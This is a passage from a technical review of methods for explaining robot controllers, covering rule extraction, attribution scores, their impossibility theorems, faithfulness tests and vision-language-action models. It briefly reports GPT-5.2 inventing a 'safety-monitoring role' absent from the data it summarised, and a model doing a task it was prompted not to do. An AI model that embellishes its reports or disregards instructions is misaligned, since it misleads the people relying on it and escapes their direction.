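5. Keep the two or three quantities with the largest absolute salience, fit a second surrogate with eight or nine rules, and replace each rule's formula with its average output.

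Salience is closer to an average gradient than to an integrated gradient because it uses no baseline. It also depends on units. Measuring a distance in centimetres instead of metres would divide its coefficient by 100, so the ranking is meaningful only if the quantities have comparable ranges.

#### Results for two phases

In one run, the target was behind an obstacle. The robot first went around the obstacle and then turned back towards the target.

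| Quantity | Salience while passing the obstacle | Salience while turning back |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle angle | 0.0740 | 0.0009 |
| Target angle | 0.0708 | 0.0434 |
| Obstacle distance | 0.0071 | 0.0198 |
| Target distance | 0.0059 | 0.0602 |

The method kept the two angles for the first phase. The resulting nine rules fit in a small table showing how sharply the robot turns for each combination of angles.

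| | Obstacle angle low | Obstacle angle medium | Obstacle angle high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target angle low** | 0.340 | 0.360 | 0.290 |
| **Target angle medium** | 0.354 | 0.265 | 0.236 |
| **Target angle high** | 0.246 | 0.195 | 0.217 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the robot consistently turns harder the closer the obstacle is to straight ahead. That is true on average, but two of the three rows contain an exception. With the target ahead, for example, the robot turns most sharply at a medium obstacle angle.

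The nearly equal salience of the two angles is also hard to interpret. The target and the obstacle were on the same line when the manoeuvre began, so their angles were probably similar for part of this phase, and a surrogate can divide salience between similar inputs almost arbitrarily. Because the surrogate predicts how sharply the robot turns but not in which direction, its rules cannot show whether the robot was turning away from the obstacle or towards the target.

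In the second phase, the rules show when the obstacle's distance affects the turning strength. When the robot is close to the target and facing it, the turning strength is 0.22 if the obstacle is near and 0.36 if it is far. When the robot is far from the target and facing away from it, the obstacle's distance makes almost no difference (0.551 against 0.547). The salience of 0.0198 is an average over these situations, so it does not show when the distance matters.

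A single score per input loses less information when the inputs do not interact, as in the group's other example, a controller that balances a pole on a cart. In one region of states, raising the angular velocity from low to high adds about 3,670 to the force at every pole angle, while raising the angle from low to high adds about 460. The salience values, 0.437 for velocity and 0.070 for angle, also indicate that velocity matters far more.

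#### Fidelity and user evaluation

In a wider test, Yin and colleagues added the robot's speed, bringing the number of quantities to five, and explained the Turtlebot controller in 100 small regions on each of four maps. They compared their method with SHAP, LIME and MAPLE, another method based on local models. The table shows the results averaged over the four maps.

| Method | Faithfulness score | Monotonicity score | Surrogate's R² |
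|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable Control Framework | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| SHAP | 0.56 | 0.59 | – |
| LIME | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| MAPLE | 0.41 | 0.60 | – |

The faithfulness score is the correlation between each quantity's salience and its estimated effect on the output. The monotonicity score measures whether the ranking puts quantities with larger effects first. A random order would score about 0.5, so none of the methods ranks the quantities much better than chance.

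The five quantities leave out the two more distant obstacles, so they do not determine the controller's 14 inputs. Yin and colleagues therefore calculated both scores with a second model, a kernel regression that estimates the command from the five quantities. The faithfulness score measures how well an explanation agrees with this regression, which may differ from the controller.

The surrogate's R² ranged from 0.74 to 0.80 across the maps, compared with 0.24 to 0.29 for LIME. But the surrogate has 243 rules, one for each combination of three levels of five quantities, and each rule has its own formula, whereas LIME fits a single formula. Yin and colleagues give no fidelity figure for the sets of eight or nine rules that a person would read.

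Their pole-balancing experiment shows why accuracy near one state is not enough in a closed loop. A surrogate trained only on states near the starting point had an average force error of 5, compared with 103 for one trained on all states. But when each surrogate controlled the pole, the first was slightly worse at reproducing the original movement, with an angle error of 0.0247 against 0.0228. Adding data from all states cut the error to 0.0034, and training on the movement itself cut it to 0.0012. The published Turtlebot results don't include a test like this.

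The "simulated user experiment" had no human participants. Yin and colleagues describe an imaginary engineer who wonders why the robot turned sharply, reads the explanations and understands. They also used a language model, GPT-5.2, to write reports from the scores and rules. In the report on the second phase, GPT-5.2 gave obstacle distance a "safety-monitoring role", a purpose that appears in neither the scores nor the rules.

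In a separate test on 1,000 generated requests, small language models correctly recognised whether a request concerned one state, a region or the whole controller 94.5% to 100% of the time. This shows that the program can usually select the right type of explanation, but not that its reports are accurate or useful.

### Choosing rule conditions with attributions

Attributions can also guide the search for rules. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, do this in a program called LEGIBLE. It works as follows:

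1. Run the controller for 600 episodes and divide each numerical input into intervals.
2. Apply LIME to a sample of decisions and add up each input's importance for taking or avoiding each action.
3. Learn rules with RIPPER, an algorithm that builds each rule one condition at a time. RIPPER normally selects the condition with the highest information gain, a measure of how well it separates the action from the others. LEGIBLE multiplies this gain by the input's importance.
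4. Keep rules that are right at least 90% of the time and apply to at least 1% of states.
5. Use known symmetries to derive new rules. For example, "don't go north if there is a wall to the north" also gives rules for east, south and west.
6. Run the controller again while enforcing the derived rules, and check whether the reward increases.

The third step can separate inputs that are indistinguishable in the log. In the earlier example, a sensor u duplicates d, but the toy controller ignores u. In the toy log, "d below 1" and "u below 1" both cover four left turns and one right turn, so each has an information gain of 4 × (log₂ 0.8 − log₂ 0.5) = 2.7. LIME varies the two sensors separately, which shows that u has no effect. Multiplying each gain by the input's importance reduces the value for u to zero, so d ranks higher.

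Tappler and colleagues tested LEGIBLE on six versions of Pac-Man and five driving simulations, with five trained controllers for each. The table shows some of the results. The second and third columns give the share of rule sets that significantly increased the reward when enforced. The random rules were similar in length to the learned rules and used values from them.

| Task | Derived rules (%) | Random rules (%) | Original reward | Reward with best rules | Reward after twice the training |
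|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, small | 13 | 1 | 1,024 | 1,269 | 1,018 |
| Pac-Man, original size | 16 | 0 | 1,591 | 2,014 | 1,552 |
| Highway | 5 | 14 | 42 | 110 | 69 |
| Highway, fast version | 12 | 20 | 48 | 194 | 74 |
| Merging | 16 | 24 | 24 | 29 | 26 |
| Roundabout | 11 | 6 | 361 | 777 | 499 |

Doubling the training improved the controllers less than the rules did, though random rules exposed more weaknesses in three of the driving tasks. Tappler and colleagues suggest that their chosen symmetries may not suit those tasks, or that the controllers have other weaknesses. No experiment removed the LIME weighting, so it is unclear how much the attributions contribute.

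As with the antenna rules, a higher reward shows that a rule improves the controller's actions, not that it describes them. If the controller already followed a rule everywhere, enforcing it would change nothing. The reward increases because the derived rules correct actions that the controller gets wrong. Only the 90% accuracy requirement checks whether the original rules match the controller's behaviour.

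The learned rules helped explain one observed fault. Controllers trained with the PPO algorithm chased ghosts recklessly and often ran into dangerous ones, unlike those trained with the DQN algorithm. In the small Pac-Man level, ghosts appeared about equally often in the rules for both (0.78 for PPO and 0.82 for DQN), but whether a ghost was vulnerable appeared much less often in the rules for PPO (0.21) than in those for DQN (0.60). This difference fits the behaviour, although Tappler and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing only the ghosts' vulnerability.

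LEGIBLE has not been tested on robots and needs a fixed list of actions. The poster *Testing and Improving RL Policies via Rule Learning*, by Lopez-Miguel, Tappler and Bartocci, lists continuous actions as an extension.

Attributions can also influence which states a surrogate learns from. SILVER, an earlier method, used Shapley values to build a linear policy from a small set of selected states, and *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) extended it to Atari games. *ReShap* instead trains its surrogates on every recorded state and uses Shapley values only to describe how the inputs influence the controller. Qian and colleagues found that decision trees generally worked better than linear models, but the trees for Atari games use 16 features that a neural network extracts from the screen. A condition on one of these features is hard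 to understand without first working out what the feature represents.

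## Does the explanation describe what the controller computes, and how can that be tested?

A controller can work quite differently from what a reader would conclude, even when a rule matches every logged action or attribution scores add up exactly. Small changes to the toy controller show how this happens.

### A right turn missing from the log

Suppose a second controller is identical to the toy controller when the obstacle is at least 0.3 m away. As the distance falls from 0.3 m to 0.295 m, its obstacle term drops from 1.4 to −2, and it stays at −2 for anything closer, so the robot turns hard right unless its goal is far to the left. The nearest obstacle in the toy log is at 0.5 m, so both controllers would produce the same log. A method that uses only the log would therefore extract the same rules for both, with the same fidelity and coverage.

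Whether integrated gradients detects the difference depends on the baseline. The table gives the distance scores for the first logged state, with d = 0.5 and b = 0.2.

| Baseline | Original controller | Altered controller |
|---|---|---|
| Clear path (d = 2, b = 0) | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| All zeros (d = 0, b = 0) | −1.0 | +3.0 |

The line from the clear-path baseline runs from 2 m to 0.5 m and never reaches the altered region. The line from the all-zero baseline crosses it, but the score of +3.0 does not show where the right turn begins.

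A computer could also miss the drop on that line. If it samples 24 points, about 2 cm apart, none falls within the critical half centimetre, and distance gets a score of −0.42. The scores then add up to −0.22, but the output changes by 3.2, so the completeness check would at least reveal an error. An analyst who suspected a hidden region could query the controller at 0.2 m. *Fanoos*, which calculates the possible outputs for whole boxes of inputs, would find the right turn even if the analyst suspected nothing.

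### The same behaviour from different networks

Implementation invariance is useful for explaining behaviour, but it means that integrated gradients can't show how a network computes its output. One network might compute the swerve directly from the distance, as the toy network does, while another might simulate the next two seconds internally and pick a turn that avoids a collision. If both networks output the same turn rate for every input, integrated gradients gives them the same scores, whichever baseline is used.

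Scores for units inside a network, such as those Rush and colleagues calculated for a walking robot, depend on how the network is built, so two networks that behave identically can have different scores.

The goal of training is equally hard to recover. A reward that penalises collisions and a reward for swerving left near obstacles might both produce w = b + 2·max(0, 1 − d). In that case, no rule or input attribution can show which reward the developers used.

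### One score for opposite responses

Consider two controllers that set only a forward speed v, in metres per second, and use only the distance to the obstacle:

- Controller A: v = 0.2 + 0.4d
- Controller B: v = 0.2 + ⅔·|d − 0.8|

Controllers A and B both drive at 1 m/s when the obstacle is 2 m away and at 0.4 m/s when it is 0.5 m away. With a single input, completeness requires that input's score to equal the whole change in output, so distance gets −0.6 for both controllers from a baseline of 2 m. But if the obstacle comes 10 cm closer, A slows down by 0.04 m/s and B speeds up by 0.07 m/s.

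The score correctly measures how much slower the robot moves than it would on a clear path, but it doesn't show how the robot will respond to the next small change. The plain gradients at 0.5 m (0.4 for A and −0.67 for B) show that directly.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem affects every complete and linear attribution method, including integrated gradients and Shapley values. A method is linear in this sense if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

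Their central theorem concerns one input and a range around its actual value. For any behaviour within that range and any score, some model has exactly that behaviour and that score. The construction is much like that of controllers A and B. One can give a rising and a falling speed the same score by keeping both as they are near 0.5 m, choosing each speed at the baseline so that its difference from the speed at 0.5 m gives that score, and joining the two parts with straight lines.

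Now take any procedure that uses only the score to decide whether speed rises or falls with distance. Its sensitivity is its lowest probability of a correct answer among controllers whose speed rises, and its specificity is the same for controllers whose speed falls. Since a rising and a falling controller can share a score, the procedure treats them alike, and

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss, with 0.5 for both, does equally well.

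The theorem has two conditions:

- The input can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside the range in question. An analyst who asks about a 10 cm change in distance and uses a baseline 1.5 m away meets this condition.
- The possible models include ones that combine the behaviour in question with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size, built from units like those in the toy network, can do this.

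This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish how often the scores mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also study a family of simple models, axⁿ − x, where a is a random number. At x = 1, with suitable baselines, the score's sign differs from the slope's for between a quarter and a half of the models.

They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For inputs varied by up to 10% of their range, they used attribution methods to judge whether increasing an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. Integrated gradients and Shapley values performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. None of the networks controlled a robot. A controller with a few dozen sensor readings is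 probably more like the tabular cases, which would favour plain gradients for questions about small changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model. For ten inputs and a model whose output cannot change faster than a known rate, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a small effect more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. Simple questions can need far fewer. For example, a single query at 0.4 m distinguishes controller A from controller B.

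*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) explains an action by querying the controller itself, so a surrogate's errors cannot affect the answer. Its program searches outwards from a state to find the connected region in which the action stays the same, and the smallest changes to the state that change the action. The method needs states with discrete values.

### When an explanation rules something out

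Attribution is still useful in some cases despite the theorems. Every common method gives the right answer for a linear model, as does the gradient for an infinitesimal change. A comparison with the baseline can also be what an engineer wants, as with the obstacle's contribution to the original toy controller's turn.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines how much an explanation's informativeness depends on prior knowledge of the model. The paper calls an explanation informative if it rules out some way the model could behave on other inputs, beyond what the output already rules out. The table lists some of the paper's results.

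| Explanation of one decision | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even with a limit on its slope | a function whose slope is limited and cannot change abruptly |
| Shapley values | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Rule with known exceptions | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
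| Rule without exceptions | – | a tree of any depth |

The last two rows matter for extracted rules. If "obstacle near, so turn left" is right in 80% of the states it covers, any new state could be an exception. A rule without exceptions correctly gives the controller's action in every state it covers. A log cannot prove that a rule has no exceptions, but *Fanoos* can prove it for the boxes it analyses.

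Prior knowledge could rule out the hidden right turn. Suppose an engineer knows that the turn rate can never change by more than 10 per metre of distance. The turn rate is 1.2 in the first logged state, so it cannot drop to −1.8 just below 0.3 m, because a fall of 3.0 over 0.2 m would need a slope of about 15. A single query therefore gives information about nearby states as well as the queried one, but only when such a limit is known.

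Correlated sensors cause a further problem when analysts rank inputs by importance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose a robot has two identical distance sensors. One training run produces a controller that uses the first sensor, and another run produces a controller that uses the second. A faithful ranking has to change between runs, and a stable ranking is wrong for at least one of the controllers. The analyst can avoid this by declaring the sensors tied, but the ranking is then incomplete.

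### Deletion and insertion

In a deletion test, the analyst replaces inputs one after another, starting with the highest-scoring, and records how quickly the output changes. An insertion test starts with every input replaced and restores the highest-scoring ones first. In the toy state, replacing the distance with 2 m lowers w from 1.2 to 0.2, while replacing the bearing with 0 lowers it only to 1.0, so an attribution that ranks distance first passes the deletion test.

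*Do RUL explanations hold up?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies these tests to networks that predict how many more cycles a jet engine will last. The inputs are sensor readings from 30 consecutive cycles, which resemble a robot's log more than images do. The explanation methods are integrated gradients, occlusion (setting small groups of readings to zero and measuring the effect) and a network's own attention weights. The paper measures similarity by rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings.

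| Method | Change in prediction after deleting the top 20% (cycles) | Similarity after adding slight noise | Similarity after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 35.8 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Occlusion | 35.3 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Attention weights | 12.6 | 0.98 | – |

All three methods were equally stable under noise, but deleting the readings that attention ranked highest had much less effect than deleting those ranked highest by the other two methods. Stability is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is faithful to what the controller computes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to attention, which came from a different type of network and could rank only moments in time, not sensors.

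It also favours the other two methods, because the deletion test replaced readings with zero, the same reference value that the study's integrated gradients and occlusion use. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that the choice of replacement can determine which method scores best, even for a linear model. For example, if a motor command equals p + 3q, with p = 5 and q = 1, setting p to zero lowers the command by 5 and setting q to zero lowers it by 3, so p should rank first. But the same amount of noise changes the command three times as much when added to q as when added to p, so under that test q should rank first. For a linear model, integrated gradients gives the best possible ranking when the test uses zeros, and the plain gradient does when it uses noise.

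Picard and colleagues found the same instability in an image classifier. The deletion ranking of more than 15 attribution methods changed depending on what replaced the deleted pixels. Insertion rankings were more stable, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike those the network normally receives.

#### Tests on game-playing agents

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compares five methods of producing saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image with the highest attribution. It tests them on controllers trained by reinforcement learning to play four video games. One method covers a patch of the screen and measures how the network's estimate of future reward changes. The table shows this method's insertion scores for Pac-Man, where higher is better.

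| Replacement pixels in the test | Maps made with black patches | Maps made with grey patches | Random maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.08 | about as low as random maps | 0.53 |
| Random colours | 0.54 | 2.98 | 0.85 |

The maps made with black patches did far better than random maps in one test and worse in the other. No method did well in every version of the test. A single deletion or insertion score may therefore measure how well the test matches the method.

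#### The right output for the wrong reason

A high insertion score can also come from a different computation inside the network. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, created maps for image classifiers by directly maximising the insertion score. To check how the network reached its answer, they took the original image and switched off internal channels one at a time, always choosing the one that lowered the network's confidence most, until it had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with these channels off.

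About 80% of the score remained, so the network was mostly recognising the partial images through other channels. The optimised masks could also make the network recognise the object in an entirely black image. Zhang and McMillan conclude that controlling the output is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful attribution. A partly erased observation might similarly trigger a robot's correct motor command through a part of the network that played no role in the original decision.

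### Sensor readings that cannot occur

A controller cannot take "unknown" as an input, so deleting a reading means replacing it with another number. This can produce a physically impossible state. For example, the A1 robot's knees cannot reach an angle of zero, and its forward velocity cannot be zero while the joint readings show a fast trot. A large change in the network's output may then be caused by the impossible state rather than the missing information.

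In the altered toy controller, setting the distance to zero changes the turn rate from 1.2 to −1.8. This reveals a real property of the function, but that property has no effect on a robot that never comes within 0.3 m of an obstacle.

More realistic replacements can cause the opposite error. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) handles missing inputs using only states that match the known inputs, as conditional Shapley values do. The earlier toy robot has a duplicate distance sensor that its controller ignores. If the analyst deletes the first sensor's reading and fills it in from the duplicate, the controller's output stays the same, which wrongly suggests that the first sensor does not matter.

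Picard and colleagues found this trade-off in images, where none of the standard replacements they tested both removed the information and kept the picture realistic. They reduced the problem, without eliminating it, by computing a replacement image that produces almost no activity in one of the network's last layers.

Another approach is to generate a plausible scene. *Counterfactual Explanation and Causal Inference In Service of Robustness in Robot Control* (Smith and Ramamoorthy, 2020) trains a network to alter a robot's camera image as little as possible so that the controller's output reaches a chosen target. A second network learns to detect altered images, which pushes the first to produce realistic ones. The paper applies this method to a real PR2 robot that cannot reach an object when the gap between two objects is too wide. The second network may miss unrealistic changes, so moving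 the actual objects is still a more reliable test.

### Randomising the weights

A much simpler test checks whether an explanation depends on the trained network at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaces a network's weights with random ones, either layer by layer or all at once, and compares the attributions before and after. Attributions that barely change cannot describe anything the network learned.

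Suppose random weights change the toy network's second layer from 2h₁ + h₂ − h₃ to 0.5h₁ − 3h₂ + h₃. With the clear-path baseline, the scores for the first logged state change from +1.0 and +0.2 to +0.25 and −0.6, so integrated gradients passes the randomization test. It also passes with the all-zero baseline, even though that baseline's distance score is easy to misread. The test can detect a method whose scores don't depend on the network, but passing it doesn't show that the scores are faithful.

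Some popular methods produce maps that hardly depend on the network's weights. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network, as one of them. However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images used. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the correct answer, guided backpropagation highlighted that object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a network with random weights. A method may therefore fail this comparison because the test images contain only one thing to highlight.

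Huber and colleagues ran this check on their game-playing agents. Most of the five methods clearly depended on the weights, but one, which blurs small circles of the screen, produced maps that barely changed when they randomised the output layer. This method measured how blurring changed the network's outputs for all possible actions. When it measured only the output for the chosen action, its maps depended much more strongly on the weights.

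The check would also work for explanations in words. If a language model describes an untrained, randomly moving robot as carefully avoiding obstacles, there is little reason to trust its description of the trained robot.

### Changing the environment

Researchers can also test an explanation by changing the situation it refers to. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) began by checking how often this had been done for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Of 90 papers that cited saliency methods, 11 made a total of 46 claims about agents' behaviour. The papers treated the highlighted areas as the agent's focus in all 46 claims, and went on to explain its behaviour in 40. They gave further or more direct experimental evidence for only three.

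Some of the claims were untestable. For example, it is unclear what observation could refute the claim that an agent had mistaken a diver for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which objects the map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should follow.

They also distinguish three kinds of change, which have close parallels in robots. Overwriting one distance reading in software changes the input but not the world. Moving an obstacle sideways changes the world but preserves the feature of interest, such as the obstacle's distance. Driving the robot closer to an obstacle changes both the distance and the goal's bearing, so either could cause a different turn.

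#### Three experiments

Atrey and colleagues used versions of two Atari games in which they could set the position of every object. A trained network played each game, and the researchers recorded saliency maps before and after each change.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A well-known claim is that agents learn to aim at a "tunnel", a gap that lets the ball reach the top rows. A saliency map did highlight such a gap, but the highlighting weakened when the wall of bricks was moved sideways in one direction and strengthened when it was moved in the other. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original highlighting. The highlighting therefore depended on where the tunnel was, not just on its presence.

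In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. The researchers held the displayed score constant, reset it repeatedly, replaced it with random numbers, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected how much reward the agent earned, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score stayed very close to its original pattern. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but they gave almost no indication of when changing it would make the agent play badly.

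The third hypothesis, based on watching the saliency maps, was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach. Data from 1,000 recorded frames gave this little support, since the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency was weak and differed in direction between enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, all five correlations were between −0.07 and 0.04.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but cannot establish explanations. Their Breakout experiment supports this only in part. They measured whether the highlighting followed the tunnel when it was moved, but not whether the agent still aimed at it. The result therefore undermines the map as evidence that the agent aims at the tunnel, but does not refute that claim. Counting how often the ball went towards the moved tunnel would have tested it directly.

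*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines saliency with behavioural experiments, including some on simulated bodies that move under visual control. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) add random disturbances to a controller's actions, rather than its inputs, while it runs. They then fit a simplified causal model of how the disturbances affect the total reward, in tasks that include robot table tennis. This can reveal which parts of a movement matter for success, but not which sensor reading produced them.

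### Plausible explanations and correct behaviour

An explanation that highlights the right object does not necessarily show that the controller uses that object. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested the link between what an explanation highlights and what a model uses by training image classifiers to produce better-looking explanations. The classifiers had to recognise items of clothing in front of unrelated backgrounds. The training images also contained a shortcut, such as a coloured square in the corner that matched the correct answer in up to 95% of cases.

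Some training objectives rewarded the network for attributions that fell on the clothing. They increased the share of attribution there by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on images with a random shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Another objective trained the network on copies of the images that showed only the clothing. It raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the explanations less.

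Networks that behaved better did not always have more faithful explanations. When the background was a 95% reliable shortcut, training on the clothing alone made the network more accurate and less dependent on the background, but all six attribution methods became less faithful, as measured by altering the highlighted pixels. With the coloured square, combining all the objectives made the network more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, and made the explanations look better, but faithfulness fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training had shifted the explanations towards the clothing more than it had shifted the network's behaviour. Conversely, an untreated network's explanation could be highly faithful because it highlighted the square.

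These were small image classifiers, but the coffee-making arm could have the same problem. Developers might train it until its attributions fall on the cup, yet it could still follow the bowl. Moving the bowl would show whether it does.

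## Do these methods still work on robots driven by large vision-language-action models?

Attribution methods still work on vision-language-action models after some changes, but nobody appears to have extracted a useful set of if-then rules from one. A vision-language-action model is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Developers typically take a model already trained on images and text from the internet and train it further on robot demonstrations. The five models examined in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) have between 450 million and 7 billion parameters, compared with about 191,000 in the Go1's walking controller.

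### Images, chunks of actions and missing predicates

A joint angle always describes the same joint, but a patch of a camera image may show a bowl at one moment and bare table the next. Averaging each input's score over a run, as in the ranking of the A1's sensors, would therefore reveal little about image patches. Vision-language-action models also have many more inputs. Evo-1, the model that Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026) explain in *GRAF-VLA*, divides each camera view into 256 patches and processes a sequence of 1,024 patches and pieces of text, plus the state of the robot's body.

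Evo-1 outputs actions in chunks of 50, and the robot carries out the first 14 or 15 before the model receives new images. The decoder, the part of the network that outputs actions, produces each chunk by denoising, starting with random numbers and refining them in 32 steps. The same images can therefore lead to different actions, so Agrawal and colleagues use the same starting numbers whenever they compare two inputs.

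The main obstacle to rule extraction is the lack of a short list of named sensors from which to build predicates. ORCAID, the July 2026 method of Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, uses linear inequalities over state values as its conditions. For a camera image, such a condition would compare a weighted sum of pixel values with a threshold, which nobody could interpret.

A second model can supply predicates by examining the images. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) asks a vision-language model whether a statement such as "no objects are on the table" is true, false or unknown, and treats "unknown" as false. Rules built from these answers would describe what the second model detects in the images, which the controller may not use.

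Another option is a probe, a simple classifier that reads a predicate from the controller's internal activations. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) used 66 probes on the 33 hidden layers of the OpenVLA model. They covered 224 predicates about objects, such as whether one object is on another, and 12 about the robot's action. But the object predicates alone allow 3²²⁴ possible conditions, so an analyst would have to discard most of the predicates before searching for rules.

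Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, also object that a probe shows only that information is present in a network, not that the network uses it. In an experiment by Grant and colleagues, for example, probes identified the type of prompt from late layers with over 99% accuracy. Yet when π0.5 was prompted not to do a task, it did it anyway in 29 of 30 runs.

### GRAF-VLA: combining attention and gradients

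Attention weights show which image patches and words the model draws on, but not whether they affect the action. GRAF-VLA therefore combines the weights with gradients:

1. Run the model and record the attention weights in its language part and, at each of the 32 denoising steps, in its decoder.
2. Square the decoder's outputs, add them up over all steps, and calculate the gradient of this total with respect to every attention weight.
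3. Multiply each attention weight by its gradient and replace negative results with zero. If a bowl has an attention weight of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.4, it gets 0.2. A patch of wall with a weight of 0.3 and a gradient of −0.1 gets 0.
4. Combine the results across layers, with more weight on later layers and on those with larger gradients.
5. Put the scores from the language part and the decoder on a common scale and add them, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.
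6. For the body state, multiply each reading by its gradient, then scale the results by the relevance of the whole state in the decoder.

The second step squares the outputs, so the scores relate to the size of the outputs and not their direction. The scores also don't add up to a change in output, so we can't apply the completeness check used for integrated gradients.

#### Masking patches while the robot acts

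Agrawal and colleagues instead tested the scores with a version of the deletion and insertion tests in which the robot acts on the altered images. Each time the model received new images, they recalculated the scores and removed the highest-scoring patches inside the vision part of the network before the robot acted. As a control, they removed the same number of patches at random. They also compared GRAF-VLA with AGVP, which averages attention weights without using gradients.

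The table shows the robot's success rate on two sets of simulated tasks, 50 from Meta-World and 40 from LIBERO, with ten runs per task. A lower rate is better when patches are removed, and a higher rate is better when only the top patches are kept. The AGVP column shows results for the better version of AGVP, which uses only early layers.

| Tasks | Change to the image | Random patches (%) | AGVP (%) | GRAF-VLA (%) |
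|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | top 10% removed | 65.8 | 35.4 | 18.8 |
| Meta-World | top 30% removed | 49.2 | 17.0 | 6.6 |
| Meta-World | only top 30% kept | 12.6 | 22.8 | 47.8 |
| LIBERO | top 10% removed | 84.5 | 41.5 | 59.5 |
| LIBERO | top 30% removed | 80.5 | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| LIBERO | only top 30% kept | 4.8 | 56.0 | 37.0 |
| LIBERO | only top 70% kept | 80.0 | 80.8 | 86.0 |

Both methods find patches that matter much more than random ones. GRAF-VLA is clearly better on Meta-World, while AGVP is better on LIBERO when the change affects few patches. Part of GRAF-VLA's lead may come from tuning. Agrawal and colleagues chose its settings using the same kind of test with different random seeds, but kept AGVP's published settings.

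Some of the highlighted regions are hard to explain. At the start of a run with the instruction to put a bowl on a plate, "bowl" scored highest in the text, but a bottle scored highest in the images. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the model may treat the bottle as an obstacle, which could be tested by moving it. In LIBERO, high scores also appeared in empty corners of the image. The researchers attribute these scores to the known tendency of such networks to store information about the whole scene in patches with little content of their own, but they have not tested this directly.

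Agrawal and colleagues also measured how much masking would have changed the robot's next actions while the robot always acted on the full image. On Meta-World, masking the top 40% of patches changed the actions slightly more with AGVP's ranking than with GRAF-VLA's (19.0 against 18.1). The order was reversed when the robot acted on the masked images. So the patches that change the next actions most are not always the ones the robot needs to complete its task.

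### Following an input's effect to the end of the run

An attribution for a single step can rank a harmless change above one that makes the robot fail. For example, hiding the wrist camera might shift every movement of a robot arm by 1 mm in the same direction, so that after 50 movements the gripper is 5 cm off and misses the cup. Another change might push the gripper 3 cm aside in one step but do no harm, because the next image lets the controller correct it.

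Many attribution methods analyze only single steps. Zhang, Xu and colleagues, for instance, blur random sets of image patches, measure how much the predicted action changes, and credit the change to the blurred patches. They do this at recorded steps so that errors do not build up. They also calculate what share of the most important patches shows irrelevant things, such as walls or reflections. They report that this share predicts how well a controller performs in new environments, so single-step scores can still help detect reliance on the background.

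Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, instead measure how an input affects the success of the whole run. They studied OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA that outputs eight actions at a time, on 30 LIBERO tasks. It has four types of input: an outside camera, a wrist camera, the body state and the instruction. The method works as follows:

1. Record one successful run and divide it into phases wherever the robot's actions change sharply. Move each boundary to the nearest moment at which the model receives new input. This gave three to six phases per task.
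2. Treat every combination of phase and input type as a block. A run with five phases has 20 blocks.
3. Choose some blocks and start again from the same initial state. During those blocks, replace the real input with an average image, an average body state or an empty instruction.
4. Let the robot act until the run ends. All inputs outside the chosen blocks come from the new situation, not from the recording, so the effects of each replacement carry forward.
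5. Record whether the task succeeded, repeat with other combinations, and calculate a Shapley value for each block.

Computing exact Shapley values for 20 blocks would require testing about a million combinations. Kim and Park instead use 128 random orders, which still takes 2,688 runs for one task.

#### When each input matters

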